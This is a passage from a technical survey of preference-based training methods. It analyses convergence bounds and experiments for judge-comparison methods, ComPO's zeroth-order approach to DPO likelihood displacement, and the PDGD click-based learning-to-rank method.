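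The last term does not shrink with more rounds or more judges. It contains ε_D, the smallest difference in value beyond which comparisons of D trajectories reliably favour the better policy. (The paper's definition has "maximum" where it should have "minimum".) An example from Zhang and Ying shows why the difference matters. One policy always receives a reward of 1. The other receives 2 with probability q, and otherwise takes a gamble that gives 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 the rest of the time. The second policy's value is 1 + q, so it is better for every positive q.

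At q = 0.2, a noiseless judge who sees one trajectory from each policy prefers the better policy 36% of the time. Under the logistic link, the judge prefers it 48% of the time. Asking more judges makes the majority more likely to prefer the worse policy. With noiseless judges, larger batches raise the better policy's win rate to 46% at D = 2, 49% at D = 3 and 57% at D = 4.

In general ε_D falls like H/√D, so the last term in the bound falls like D^(−1/4), and halving it takes batches 16 times as large. The paper acknowledges that people can't easily compare the average quality of hundreds of trajectories. As with pooled answers, a link that is linear over the whole range of rewards avoids the problem.

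The experiments used D = 1 and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose movements are mostly deterministic. Each method made 1,000 updates to a policy with about 6,000 weights, and 101 simulated judges compared each pair of trajectories. The judges followed either a logistic or a linear link, but the methods that need a link always assumed a logistic one. The table gives the final policy's average total reward over 50 runs.

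| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Keep the preferred policy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Inverted link | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign only | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The sign method lost about 50 points under the linear link, while the method that inverts the link lost 388 and 248. Zhang and Ying attribute the difference to the wrong link, which distorts the length of each step but not its direction. That is plausible, but the linear judges were also less sensitive near a tie, by a third on HalfCheetah and a fifth on Hopper. The method that keeps whichever policy the judges prefer lost 415 points on Hopper, even though it assumes no link.

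The reward model's poor scores are also specific to this setup. Half of its trajectories came from the initial policy and served only to fit the reward model. The policy then learned to score well on that model while its real performance fell.

### Stored pairs as a comparison oracle

All the perturbation methods so far require new judgements in every round. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses stored comparisons instead. It addresses likelihood displacement, a problem with DPO. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, but can make both less likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The problem is worst when the two answers are similar.

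For a stored pair, ComPO perturbs the model's weights in m random directions. It counts a perturbation as an improvement if the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Computing these probabilities doesn't require a judge. ComPO then estimates a direction from the resulting signs, using the sparse method of Cai and colleagues described in the section on random perturbations.

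Without the sparsity constraint, one can work out the direction this method finds. Let p be the gradient that makes the preferred answer more likely and q the one that makes the rejected answer less likely. A small perturbation z passes the test if z·p and z·q are both positive. These perturbations form a wedge, and by symmetry the average points along its middle:

p/‖p‖ + q/‖q‖.

DPO moves along p + q, so the longer gradient dominates. If p = (1, 0) and q = (−1.2, 0.3), as might happen when two answers are nearly the same, DPO moves along (−0.2, 0.3), which makes the preferred answer less likely. ComPO moves along (0.03, 0.24), which has a positive inner product with both p and q. This is how ComPO can avoid likelihood displacement in cases where DPO causes it.

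In the example, p and q are 166 degrees apart, so only about 4% of perturbations pass the test. Finding the direction with the same relative accuracy takes about 67 times as many perturbations as it would if p and q were parallel. The extra perturbations require more computation but no more human effort.

The 4% also conflicts with an assumption of the convergence theorem, that some smooth function f decreases exactly when a change of weights passes the test for every stored pair. The theorem also assumes that the gradients of f are approximately sparse, with at most about s components that matter. Under these assumptions, ComPO finds a point where the gradient of f is shorter than ε after about (s/ε²)·log(2d/s) tests, ignoring constants and a smaller logarithmic term. But wherever a smooth function has a non-zero gradient, half of all small perturbations decrease it. The test can match such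 a function only if p and q are parallel, which is least likely for the similar answers that the method targets.

Even if such an f existed, the theorem would not show whether f is the judges' utility. The test assumes the stored labels are correct, so a flipped label gives the wrong answer at every perturbation, and using more perturbations doesn't correct it. The guarantee is also for the best of the T models visited, which Chen and colleagues note cannot be identified in practice.

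The version Chen and colleagues use on real models departs further from the theorem. It trains with DPO on pairs whose two answers have clearly different likelihoods and with ComPO on the rest. It also perturbs only the output layer and replaces the sparse optimisation with clipping. They report improvements for Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges.

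*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later added an online version. This version still tests perturbations on the stored pairs, but it also generates new answers with the current model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model, and adjusts the step size accordingly. The new answers need no labels because the divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities.

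The new guarantee instead bounds how much worse the trained policy is than the best one, in terms of how badly β·log(π/π_ref) predicts true utility gaps between answers from the reference model. This requires local coverage, meaning roughly that policies within the permitted KL divergence don't often give answers that the reference model almost never gives. The KL limit does not imply coverage, so Chen and colleagues assume it separately. They also assume that the predicted gaps are accurate. Convergence of the original version still depends on the test being compatible with some unknown objective.

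In experiments with additional models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, the method again improved on existing methods, including in win rates adjusted for answer length. For individual pairs, the changes in likelihood were consistent with less displacement.

### Unbiased preferences from search clicks

Clicks on search results provide comparisons without users being asked for them. A user who skips the first result and clicks the second has in effect preferred the second. However, users click more on results near the top, so clicks partly reflect the current ranking. *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2018) introduces Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD), which corrects for this bias.

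PDGD gives every document a score and draws the ranking at random, so that higher scores make higher positions more likely. After a click, it moves the scores in favour of the clicked document and against documents that the user probably saw and didn't click. To remove the effect of position, it considers the ranking R that the user saw and the ranking R′ in which the two documents of a pair trade places. It multiplies the update by

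P(R′)/(P(R) + P(R′)).

Multiplying the probability of showing R by this weight gives the same result as multiplying the probability of showing R′ by its own weight. For example, suppose there are only two documents and the model ranks A above B 90% of the time. Clicks under the common ranking get a weight of 0.1 and clicks under the rare one a weight of 0.9, so the product is 0.09 for both. If users treat two equally relevant documents the same way when their positions are swapped, the preferences between them cancel on average. If one document is more relevant and is therefore preferred more often in comparable positions, the preferences for it outweigh those for the other.

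The expected update is therefore a sum over pairs of documents,

Σ α_ij·(∇s_i − ∇s_j),

where s_i is the score of document i and α_ij is positive if document i is more relevant than document j, negative if it is less relevant, and zero if they are equally relevant. This is the sense in which PDGD is unbiased. The signs are right, but the sizes of the weights α_ij depend on how often users see each pair, how they click and how close the current scores are. The sum need not be the gradient of any standard measure of ranking quality, or proportional to one.

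If relevance is a linear function θ*·φ of the documents' features and the scores are also linear, correct signs on the weights α_ij are enough for progress. Every term of the update has a non-negative inner product with θ*, so the whole update has a positive inner product with θ* whenever some documents differ in relevance. Otherwise, the direction of the update can also depend on the sizes of the weights. Suppose A is more relevant than B, B is more relevant than C, and their only feature takes the values 1, 2 and 0 respectively. No linear score ranks all three correctly. With equal weights on the three pairs, the update is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, which moves the model towards the ranking B, A, C, with one pair in the wrong order. If the pair A and B has four times the weight of the others, the update is −4 + 1 + 2 = −1, which moves the model towards C, A, B, with two pairs in the wrong order, even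 though every α_ij has the correct sign.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke tested PDGD using simulated clicks on search data with human relevance ratings. It learned faster than methods based on DBGD and ended with better rankings. DBGD compares whole rankings and learns about one random direction at a time, whereas PDGD can use a single click to compare several pairs of documents.
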